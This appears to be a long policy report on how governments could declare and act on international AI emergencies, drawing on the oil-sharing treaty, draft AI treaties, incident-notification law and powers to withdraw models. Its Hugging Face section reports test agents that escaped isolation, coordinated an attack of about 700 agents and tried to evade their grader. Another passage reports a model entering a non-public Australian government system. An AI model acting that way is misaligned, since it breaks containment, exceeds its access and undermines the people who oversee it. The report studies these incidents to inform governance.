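Suppose a member normally uses 2 million barrels a day, all imported, and has a tenth of the group's reserve obligations. It may consume 1.86 million barrels a day and must draw 120,000 of them from its reserves, so it is entitled to the remaining 1.74 million from production and imports. If only 1.5 million are arriving, the other members owe it 240,000 barrels a day, which it pays for at roughly commercial prices.

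The agency's staff consult oil companies and decide whether the loss has crossed the threshold. A committee of governments then has 48 hours to meet and check the figures, and another 48 to report to the Governing Board, where every member has a seat. The Board must meet within 48 hours of that report. It then has 48 hours to stop or change the measures, and if it does neither, governments must carry them out within 15 days. The process takes at most 23 days, and governments can debate the measures during the first eight.

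Stopping the measures is deliberately difficult. It takes 60 percent of a weighted vote that partly reflects oil consumption (114 of 190 votes), plus 68 of the 90 votes that members hold equally. Each of the 30 countries in the 2022 text has three of these equal votes, so at least 23 countries must agree to stop. The United States has 45 weighted votes but would still need 22 other countries to vote with it, and any eight countries can keep the measures going. The original version, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977), required 12 of 16 countries to stop them.

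Under the oil treaty, a government that wants to block action has to build a large coalition within about a week, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block action with a single vote. In return, members are protected from unexpected obligations, because the Board needs unanimity to impose any that are not already in the treaty.

Some national laws also depend on the treaty's trigger. The U.S. Code's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program* allows an American rule for sharing oil with other members to take effect only once the treaty's allocation system is running. New Zealand's Governor-General can proclaim a petroleum emergency if the country's obligations under the treaty require emergency measures. An AI treaty would need similar national laws, because otherwise it could require a government to shut down a private data centre when the government had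 no legal power to do so.

Members never activated the compulsory sharing system in its first fifty years. Sweden asked for help under the single-country rule in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, but did not get it. Members have preferred to release reserves by agreement, as they did during the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during Libya's civil war in 2011, and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2026, after war in the Gulf nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed on a sixth release, of 400 million barrels, the largest so far.

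Perhaps the threshold is too high, or ministers dislike leaving a crisis to a formula. Either way, the treaty's duty to hold reserves helped ensure there was oil to release. The AI equivalents would be worth having even if the trigger were never activated. They would be shutdown procedures practised by operators, officials who can be reached at night, and laws that let those officials act.

### What could play the part of the 7 percent?

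Oil suits an automatic trigger because anyone can measure the supply in barrels. The treaty also obliges governments to collect figures from oil companies in normal times, which gives the agency a baseline. The size of the loss is also a rough guide to the size of the response. AI has no single quantity with these advantages, though there are several partial substitutes.

Training compute is the easiest trigger to define, and drafters of AI treaties have used it. But it measures what goes into a model, so it cannot be used to detect that a finished model has escaped or is attacking hospitals. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are a better measure of the risk, but they depend on who runs the test and how hard they try.

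Disruption is the closest equivalent to lost barrels. For example, a treaty could require action once essential services in three countries had been down for twelve hours. The count would be hard to dispute, but it would come late and could set off the wrong response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A trigger based only on outages would have caused an AI emergency to be declared over an ordinary software bug. Requiring proof that AI was the cause would bring back the delay that Truby wants to avoid.

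A defined event may work better as a trigger than a quantity. In the stolen-weights case, the treaty could list certain models in advance and make the confirmed theft of their weights the trigger. Whether the weights were stolen is a yes-or-no question that the developer is well placed to answer. The duty to search for copies could then begin before the first break-in at a hospital, provided the company noticed the theft and reported it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which crossing a "red line" that governments had agreed in advance would activate particular protocols.

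A trigger based on theft would miss a model that causes harm while still on its developer's servers. A workable treaty would probably need a short list of events, each tied to its own measure, with a count of disrupted services as a fallback trigger. The oil treaty's phrase "can reasonably be expected" is also worth copying because it lets officials act on a forecast.

### Two draft AI treaties

Governments have not negotiated an AI treaty with an emergency trigger, but researchers have drafted agreements that would bind states to limits on AI development. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. It proposes a halt that might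 last decades. It is not designed for handling incidents, but several of its clauses could serve in an emergency.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body in charge of inspections. The head of that body could tighten the limits alone if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

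This thirty-day power comes close to a binding emergency declaration, but a single Council member may be able to block its use before the thirty days are over. The draft also gives each member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and it does not say that members must wait until the period ends to use it.

Other countries would have less say than under the Montreal Protocol. They could suggest amendments, but amendments would take effect once the Council agreed. India or France, for example, would in effect let the United States and China rewrite its obligations. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable.

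The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. The main limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could order a pause to that run or to a whole class of runs.

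As a first step in verification, countries would have 120 days to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so smaller groups pose little danger of a secret breach. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use would help establish what the chips were doing. If the technical body couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch them off.

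A party could also request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access due within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries use their intelligence services to run their own checks.

A party accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but again only if both members agreed. Without their agreement, any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules could still take "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties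 would promise not to retaliate.

That clause would not make a strike on a non-member lawful, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that hasn't joined it. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence and argue that the speed of the threat may require acting first. Most governments that accept acting first do so only when an attack is about to happen, and it would be hard to show that a training run meets that condition.

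The agreement would be less useful against stolen weights than its severity suggests. The register of chips would show where large numbers of copies could be running, and inspectors would already have access to those buildings. But the agreement's limits apply mainly to training, and the thieves would be running a model that is already trained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of trained models would require more invasive measures, which is one reason they want to stop earlier.

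*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years earlier, along with regulation of models above 10²¹. The treaty would have entered into force sixty days after two countries ratified it, and a country could have left on six months' notice. The parties would have reviewed the limit at least once a year, but the text has no voting rule for changing it and leaves that to a future agency. It also has no penalties, and the parties would have settled disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

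Its most useful contribution to emergency planning is Article IV, which would require each state to write and regularly test a plan for halting a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. A government could hold these drills without trusting its rivals or waiting for an international finding. States could accept this duty now more easily than any other in the two drafts.

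### Drafting before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues see little chance of a binding agreement on frontier AI under present conditions, but think a crisis could briefly change that. They want governments to have "off-the-shelf" agreements ready. Officials would settle the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to compliance in a draft that nobody has to sign yet. The draft would be divided into modules so that governments could choose those that fit the crisis, and it would use existing enforcement mechanisms where possible.

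Their example is the Kigali Amendment, for which an American-led draft was ready years before governments could agree. The amendment also shows the limits of preparation, since it entered into force only in 2019, more than two years after its adoption. The response to the Chernobyl accident supports their case better. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in January 1985. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification.

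Countries can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratification. The oil treaty's signatories agreed to do this from 18 November 1974, the day they signed it, as far as their own laws allowed. The treaty formally came into force fourteen months later. An AI module with the same clause could apply provisionally from the day leaders signed it.

States would still have to sign, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that whether any draft is used would depend on political will at the time. Drafts also go out of date quickly in this field. A sensible draft would keep the basic duties in the main text and put its numbers in an annex that the parties could change by vote, as they can under the Montreal Protocol.

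### Objections and replies

Sovereignty is the most immediate obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade them. That reply is more a hope than an answer, because American officials have heard similar warnings at the Security Council and still rejected new global structures.

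But the United States has been more flexible in the past. It accepted majority decisions in the Montreal Protocol and an automatic trigger in the oil treaty, though in both cases the duties were narrow and it expected to benefit. A treaty limited to tracking down stolen models might meet those conditions, but one that halted frontier training would not.

Some critics fear the inspectors more than the loss of national control, because a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race would be worse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. These might restrain the international inspectors but offer little protection to a researcher whose own government misuses the monitoring.

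Verification is a particular problem for China, which Wilkinson and colleagues say cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. The Institute's draft would require much of this access, including to all training code and data for runs above the monitoring level. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could not take data away and that sensitive sites could have less intrusive checks.

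They are confident that governments can find data centres with 100,000 H100s and think finding those with 10,000 is probably feasible, but they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to locate. Chips that can reliably report their own use remotely might take another two to five years to develop. An emergency treaty could rely on much simpler checks. In the stolen-weights case, each host government has to show that certain servers are off, which an inspector can confirm without seeing any company's secrets.

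A treaty would be weakened most by the absence of the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before others caught up. They expect that if both joined, almost every other country would too, partly because only members could buy AI chips freely. The Montreal Protocol used a similar incentive by restricting trade with non-members, and every UN member eventually joined. But this pressure works on countries that need what the coalition sells, so it would not bring in the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

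Scher and colleagues therefore also sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only later. In the declaration, each would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. This promise would not require either government to admit inspectors, but it would be hard to verify.

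## What information could governments and companies be required to share?

Information sharing has more support in existing law than any other measure an AI emergency declaration might include. Treaties already require governments to warn each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and the EU and California require AI developers to report serious incidents to officials. But no treaty specifically requires a government to tell other countries when it learns of a dangerous AI incident.

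A duty to share information would have to exist before any declaration, because an international body can declare an emergency only if it has heard about one, and a company usually has the earliest evidence. A declaration could then widen the duty, for example to include technical details that aren't needed for a first alert.

### What responders would need

A first alert can be short, but several organisations would have to contribute to it.

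| What responders need | What it is for | Who probably has it first |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | Working out whether separate break-ins are connected | Victims and the security firms they hire |
| Which model is behind it | Judging what it can do and who can stop it | The developer |
| Signs by which others can detect it, such as network addresses or the traces it leaves | Letting other possible victims search their own systems | Victims, for the addresses; the developer, for the model's typical behaviour |
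| Affected systems | Deciding where to send help | Victims, cloud companies and national cybersecurity agencies |
| A technical contact | Answering follow-up questions | Each of these organisations |

In the stolen-weights case, the company knows about the theft, the hospitals have the addresses of the machines attacking them, and the three data centres know who is renting those machines. None of them has an obvious reason to call the others. The hospitals might spend days treating the break-ins as ordinary crime while the company searches for the stolen weights.

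### Treaties that oblige governments to warn each other

The Soviet government said nothing in public about Chernobyl for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident then made such warnings a legal duty. A state must "forthwith" notify every country that the accident may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The notice must give the accident's nature, time and exact location. The state must then promptly supply any other information that would help other countries limit the damage, including the probable cause and how the release is likely to develop.

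Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must report an accident when radiation may cross a border in dangerous amounts, without waiting for proof that it has. Each party must also name a contact point. The United States and China have both accepted these terms for reactors, and the terms would need few changes to apply to AI. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary under the convention, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar exception for military systems.

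The convention is hard to enforce because it has no penalties, and both the United States and China opted out of its procedures for settling disputes. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of the metal ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and sent no notification.

The IHR set tighter deadlines for disease outbreaks. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of a possible emergency and, if the event meets the criteria, another 24 to notify the WHO. Governments must report some diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, from the first case. For most other events, they must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to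 travel or trade restrictions.

The WHO can also act on information from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm it, with a first reply due within 24 hours. This helps because the government with the most to report may also be the most embarrassed. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. The reply missed the 24-hour deadline, but the WHO could ask without waiting for China to notify it. An AI body with the same power could question a government based on a hospital's complaint or a security firm's report.

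### What AI companies already have to report

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. The code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

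California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, as Zhang and colleagues describe. China's separate cybersecurity rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident.

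All of these reports go to the developer's home regulator or, in the EU's case, to the regulator of the market where the developer sells. Officials have little duty to pass them on. California's law allows the state to send a report to the federal government or to other state agencies but doesn't mention foreign authorities. The AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, and only under a confidentiality agreement.

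The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires hospitals, cloud providers and other important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If the incident also affects other member states, the national authority must inform them. These duties are close to what an international AI rule would need, but they apply only within the EU and don't require anyone to identify the AI model responsible.

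Suppose the company in the stolen-weights case also sells its model in Europe. It discovers the theft on the first day and reports it to the AI Office on the fifth, within the deadline. The break-ins begin on the eighth. For three days, European officials know that a dangerous model has been stolen, but no law requires them to tell the three countries where the thieves are renting servers. California officials might not have heard about the theft, because state law doesn't count stolen weights as a critical incident until someone has been harmed.

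### Why waiting for confirmed harm misses cases

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested rules of this kind against real events. The same team wrote the paper by Schwab and colleagues on when an incident should become an international matter. Their framework has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. AI has to be a cause of the incident.
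2. The incident must not fall under an exclusion, such as one for military uses.
3. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of weights, or a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm.
4. Incidents with the same root cause count together.
5. The assessor identifies the type of harm and rates its severity on a five-level scale.
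6. The assessor asks whether containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country may have effects in others.
8. A near miss may reveal a weakness that other systems share.

The result is one of three decisions. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The team escalated five of the ten incidents, put two on alert and discarded three.

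The escalated cases were a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, large numbers of sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among heavy chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. The alerts concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work. The discarded cases were an alleged poison plot in India, Israel's use of AI to select military targets, and a school shooting before which OpenAI allegedly failed to report the attacker's conversations to the authorities.

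Gomez and colleagues found that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require harm to have occurred before a company must report. But a developer may know that thieves have its model's weights, or that the model has given someone usable advice on a weapon, without being able to see what happens next on other people's computers or in a private laboratory. Victims see the harm but may not know that a model caused it. If the law requires proof of both the harm and the model's role in it, nobody may ever be able to report.

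They would drop the requirement of harm only if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. The stolen-weights case meets all three conditions. The EU code already calls for a report of the theft itself, which makes it better than the Act on this point, although its five-day deadline leaves a long time for copies to spread.

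Rules that treat each event separately also miss harm that builds up. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, and a single image would score as moderate harm. To address this, EU financial rules require banks to add together computer failures that share a cause, and criterion 4 does the same for AI.

The test used ten cases that the framework's designers chose and judged themselves, so it can show where the framework fails but not how often it would work. Some of the judgments were also generous. The deepfakes and the psychological harm counted as severe only in aggregate, without reaching the "severe" level in any single category of the scale. Both are serious problems, but they develop over months and would be poor grounds for an emergency declaration. Of the five escalated cases, the espionage campaign looks most like an emergency.

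Gomez and colleagues discarded the poison plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, whereas Truby wants suspicion to be enough. Truby's approach is better for a first alert, because a mistaken alert does little harm. Requiring confirmation makes more sense for the declaration.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how two companies can each hold only part of the information about an incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

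A deadline that starts when a company learns its model was involved would not have shortened those four days, because it would have started only at the end of them. A rule requiring a report as soon as agents escaped their test environment might have helped, if OpenAI's monitoring had caught the escape.

A duty on both Hugging Face and AI developers would have been more useful. Hugging Face would have had to send the attacker's addresses and traces to a central contact point, which would have passed them to every large developer. Each developer would then have had to check them against its own records, and OpenAI might have found the match within hours. Rules on AI incidents in general could also require such checks, because companies can't report incidents they don't know about.

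Faster tracing could have mattered a great deal to anyone else the agents had reached, though it would not have saved Hugging Face much trouble because the attack was already over. Hugging Face would also have known whom to ask about the intruders' aims. A victim who doesn't know this has to assume the worst and might suspect a foreign government.

The early public account was also wrong. It described a single system that had gone astray while pursuing the goal of its test, but technical reports in late August described hundreds of cooperating agents. A duty to notify should therefore require a quick notice, even if it is incomplete, and then corrections, much as the nuclear convention requires a state to keep supplying information. Punishing honest mistakes in a first notice would make companies wait until they were sure.

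It is unclear whether existing law would have required a report. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed. The agents tried to evade the automated system that graded them, which might qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would normally have had 15 days to report it.

Both companies are based in the United States, so no other government had to be involved, but that won't always be true. OpenAI has also said that in June, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No AI treaty obliged the US government to tell Australia's. Between allies,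 a phone call would probably be enough, but the same event in a Chinese ministry could look like an American attack.

### The US–China channel

The two governments agreed on a channel for this kind of event during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts they published. The White House said they had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same sentence but wrote "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet next "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

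The difference in names could matter later if American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems, because they might then see no need to report an accident with an ordinary one. Both texts promise to set up a channel but don't say that either side has to use it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

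In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes found that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

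Chinese commentators have asked for the same missing rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle which events to report, how quickly, what to share and what happens if one side fails to notify the other. Agreeing on what follows a failure to notify would make notification through the channel closer to an obligation.

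Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on basic safety limits but did not specify them. It is less clear whether officials held the separate dialogue session due that month. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described it as scheduled for November. In these accounts, neither government announced the rules that the channel lacks.

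At present, the channel is a political promise. It could still be valuable in an emergency if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two militaries had telephone links for such occasions. Officials are more likely to answer a call if they already meet regularly. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea.

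Governments also need useful information to share. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". In the Hugging Face case, the two governments would have had nothing to report over a hotline for the first four days, because neither could have known whose agents were involved.

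### Objections to a duty to notify

**Trade secrets.** Companies worry that incident reports will reveal how their models work. This is mostly manageable for a first alert, because none of the items in the table above requires the weights, the training data or the model's design. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the nuclear convention lets a state supply information in confidence. The worry is more reasonable when investigators want logs or test results, or when the recipient government has its own AI companies to help. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to EconoTimes that the United States and China begin by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

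**Security secrets.** An intelligence agency may have found the stolen model by spying on a foreign network, and an alert could expose how. The agency can sometimes leave out the source and send only the servers' addresses. A harder problem with AI is that the recipient may want the model for itself. If Washington told a rival that an exceptional hacking model was running on a server in the rival's territory, the rival might copy the weights before switching the server off, or leave it running. Sending the warning confidentially wouldn't prevent this. Washington could describe the server only as a source of attacks, which would be enough to justify a shutdown, but it would be withholding the most important fact, that the server was running the model.

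Thieves can use a public list of addresses and traces to work out what to change to avoid detection. Cybersecurity teams already limit who receives a warning until defenders have had time to act, and they usually hold back the details of a software flaw until a fix exists. The same approach would work for AI if the first recipients were the data centres, the likely victims and the other developers. The list would leak eventually, so the host governments would have to act quickly. Publishing the list is sometimes justified, for instance when thousands of small organisations are at risk and no private list could reach them.

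Companies may be afraid to report an incident because doing so invites fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a hazard first but have the least incentive to report it. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues note, but an injured customer can still sue.

Under international aviation rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI developers could report near misses in a similar way, to a body that has no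 power to punish them. But removing names would rarely hide who had sent a report, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with the many aviation workers behind NASA's millions of reports.

Governments also fear being punished for honest reporting. South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expected an honest report to lose its AI companies foreign customers would be tempted to keep quiet. No-blame reporting within one country can't solve this, because it doesn't stop people in other countries from reacting this way.

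A duty to report therefore needs to protect those who comply and seriously penalize those who don't. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, far less than a leading AI developer earns in a day, so a developer could easily decide that staying silent would cost less than reporting.

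## Could a declaration take an AI model out of use?

A declaration could take a model out of use only if the company running it agreed to stop, or if a government with authority over that company ordered it to. When a model runs only on its developer's own servers, shutting it down is technically easy and can take less than a day. Once other people hold copies of the weights, governments have to find the machines running them.

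### From closing one feature to recalling the weights

A declaration would have to specify the kind of withdrawal, because some kinds would harm the people who depend on the model much more than others.

| Measure | Who can do it | Likely speed | Cost to users | Why it fails against copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing one function | The company running the model | Hours | They lose one feature | Whoever holds the weights can remove the block |
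| Restricting who has access | The company running the model | Hours, if it knows who its customers are | Excluded customers lose everything | Thieves don't need an account |
| Suspending a hosted model | The company running the model, or its cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Every customer loses the service | The copies run elsewhere |
| Isolating a data centre | Its operator, its network suppliers, or a government with the legal power | Minutes, once someone has found the right building | Unrelated customers may go offline too | It stops only the copies in that building |
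| Recalling the weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Weeks, and perhaps never | Lawful users lose their own copies | Nobody can confirm that the last copy has gone |

Companies already take the milder steps voluntarily. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after finding a fault, as Zhang and colleagues mention, but left the rest of the service running. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a whole chatbot, Tay, within a day after it began producing racist messages. In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and confined the model to isolated test environments.

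Disabling one function of an AI model works only when the dangerous function is separate from the useful ones. Image generation, for example, can be turned off without affecting a model's other functions. But disabling a model's ability to find weaknesses in software would also take it away from defenders, such as a hospital's security team, who need the same ability as the attackers.

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks through other software, are harder to stop than chatbots. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the model's developer cuts off the agent, instructions the agent has already sent may still go through. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's server, someone can restart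 the program elsewhere. None of these interventions reverses a payment or restores a deleted record.

Isolating a data centre is much more drastic than suspending a service. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades the possible responses to an AI system that has escaped human control. The lowest level includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down parts of the network and denying the AI system computing power. At the highest level, governments would turn off electricity and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains, and losing power could disable life-support equipment. The framework is an untested proposal, but it shows that an order to shut down an AI system could involve measures of very different severity.

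Recalling a model's weights is the least realistic option. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The regulator had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Such a statement may be enough from an identifiable company with a reputation to protect, but not from people who have stolen a model's weights.

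### Which measure fits the stolen weights?

A declaration that called for a halt to "the model" could lead the developer to suspend its own service, which would probably make the stolen-weights case worse. The stolen copies would keep running, while the vetted customers would lose access, and some of them may be using the model to find and repair the flaws that the thieves exploit.

The useful measure is to disconnect the rented servers in the three host countries. The operators can do this in minutes if they know which machines are involved. If they don't, they may have to disconnect a whole building, which might also hold a clinic's records or a company's payroll. Finding the machines first is therefore worth a delay of a few hours, unless people are dying in the meantime.

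If the developer had published the weights instead, there would be even less to switch off. Download sites could remove the file and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would slow new users down. Perez found no AI-specific law aimed at the sites that distribute models. A government can also tell its own institutions not to use the software. Zhang and colleagues describe how Chinese regulators, worried about data security, restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies in early 2026. Such a restriction protects the institutions from accidents, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the software.

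### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU has the clearest legal power over a general-purpose model, and the European Commission has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

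The word "request" is misleading. The Commission can choose whether to make one, but a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Any request has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The line about withdrawal doesn't repeat this condition, so in an emergency the Commission could probably order a withdrawal without completing an evaluation, though it would have to be ready to defend that reading in court. The Commission can discuss the problem with the developer first but doesn't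 have to. If the developer offers to fix the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

The European Commission is likely to start with technical discussions with developers. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. Christoph adds that the unit supervising the most capable models is small, and that few independent experts are qualified to test them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

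Article 93 applies to developers and the European market. It would let the Commission respond within days to a declaration about a faulty commercial model, but it gives no power over a data centre where thieves are running a copy. The AI Act also requires "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, to have a stop button or something similar. The operator's staff would press it, and no public authority may. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

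A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, already contains a limited emergency procedure. When extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it, a board of national regulators can recommend action. The Commission can then require the largest online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess how their services contribute to the threat and reduce that contribution. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

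This procedure could make a large social network act on an image generator that was flooding it with fake evacuation orders. But the platform chooses the measures, so the Commission could not order a shutdown. A model that businesses reach through their own software would also usually fall outside the procedure. The procedure is more interesting as a template, because it combines a finding of crisis, a legal duty and an end date in one decision, which no AI law yet does.

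### The United States: a voluntary scheme and an unpassed bill

No American law written for AI lets a federal agency halt a running model. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before other trusted partners receive it. By its own terms, this part of the order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance (government approval before release). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed in September, is also voluntary, and Perez found nothing in it about halting a system. When the federal government got two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, it used an export-control order.

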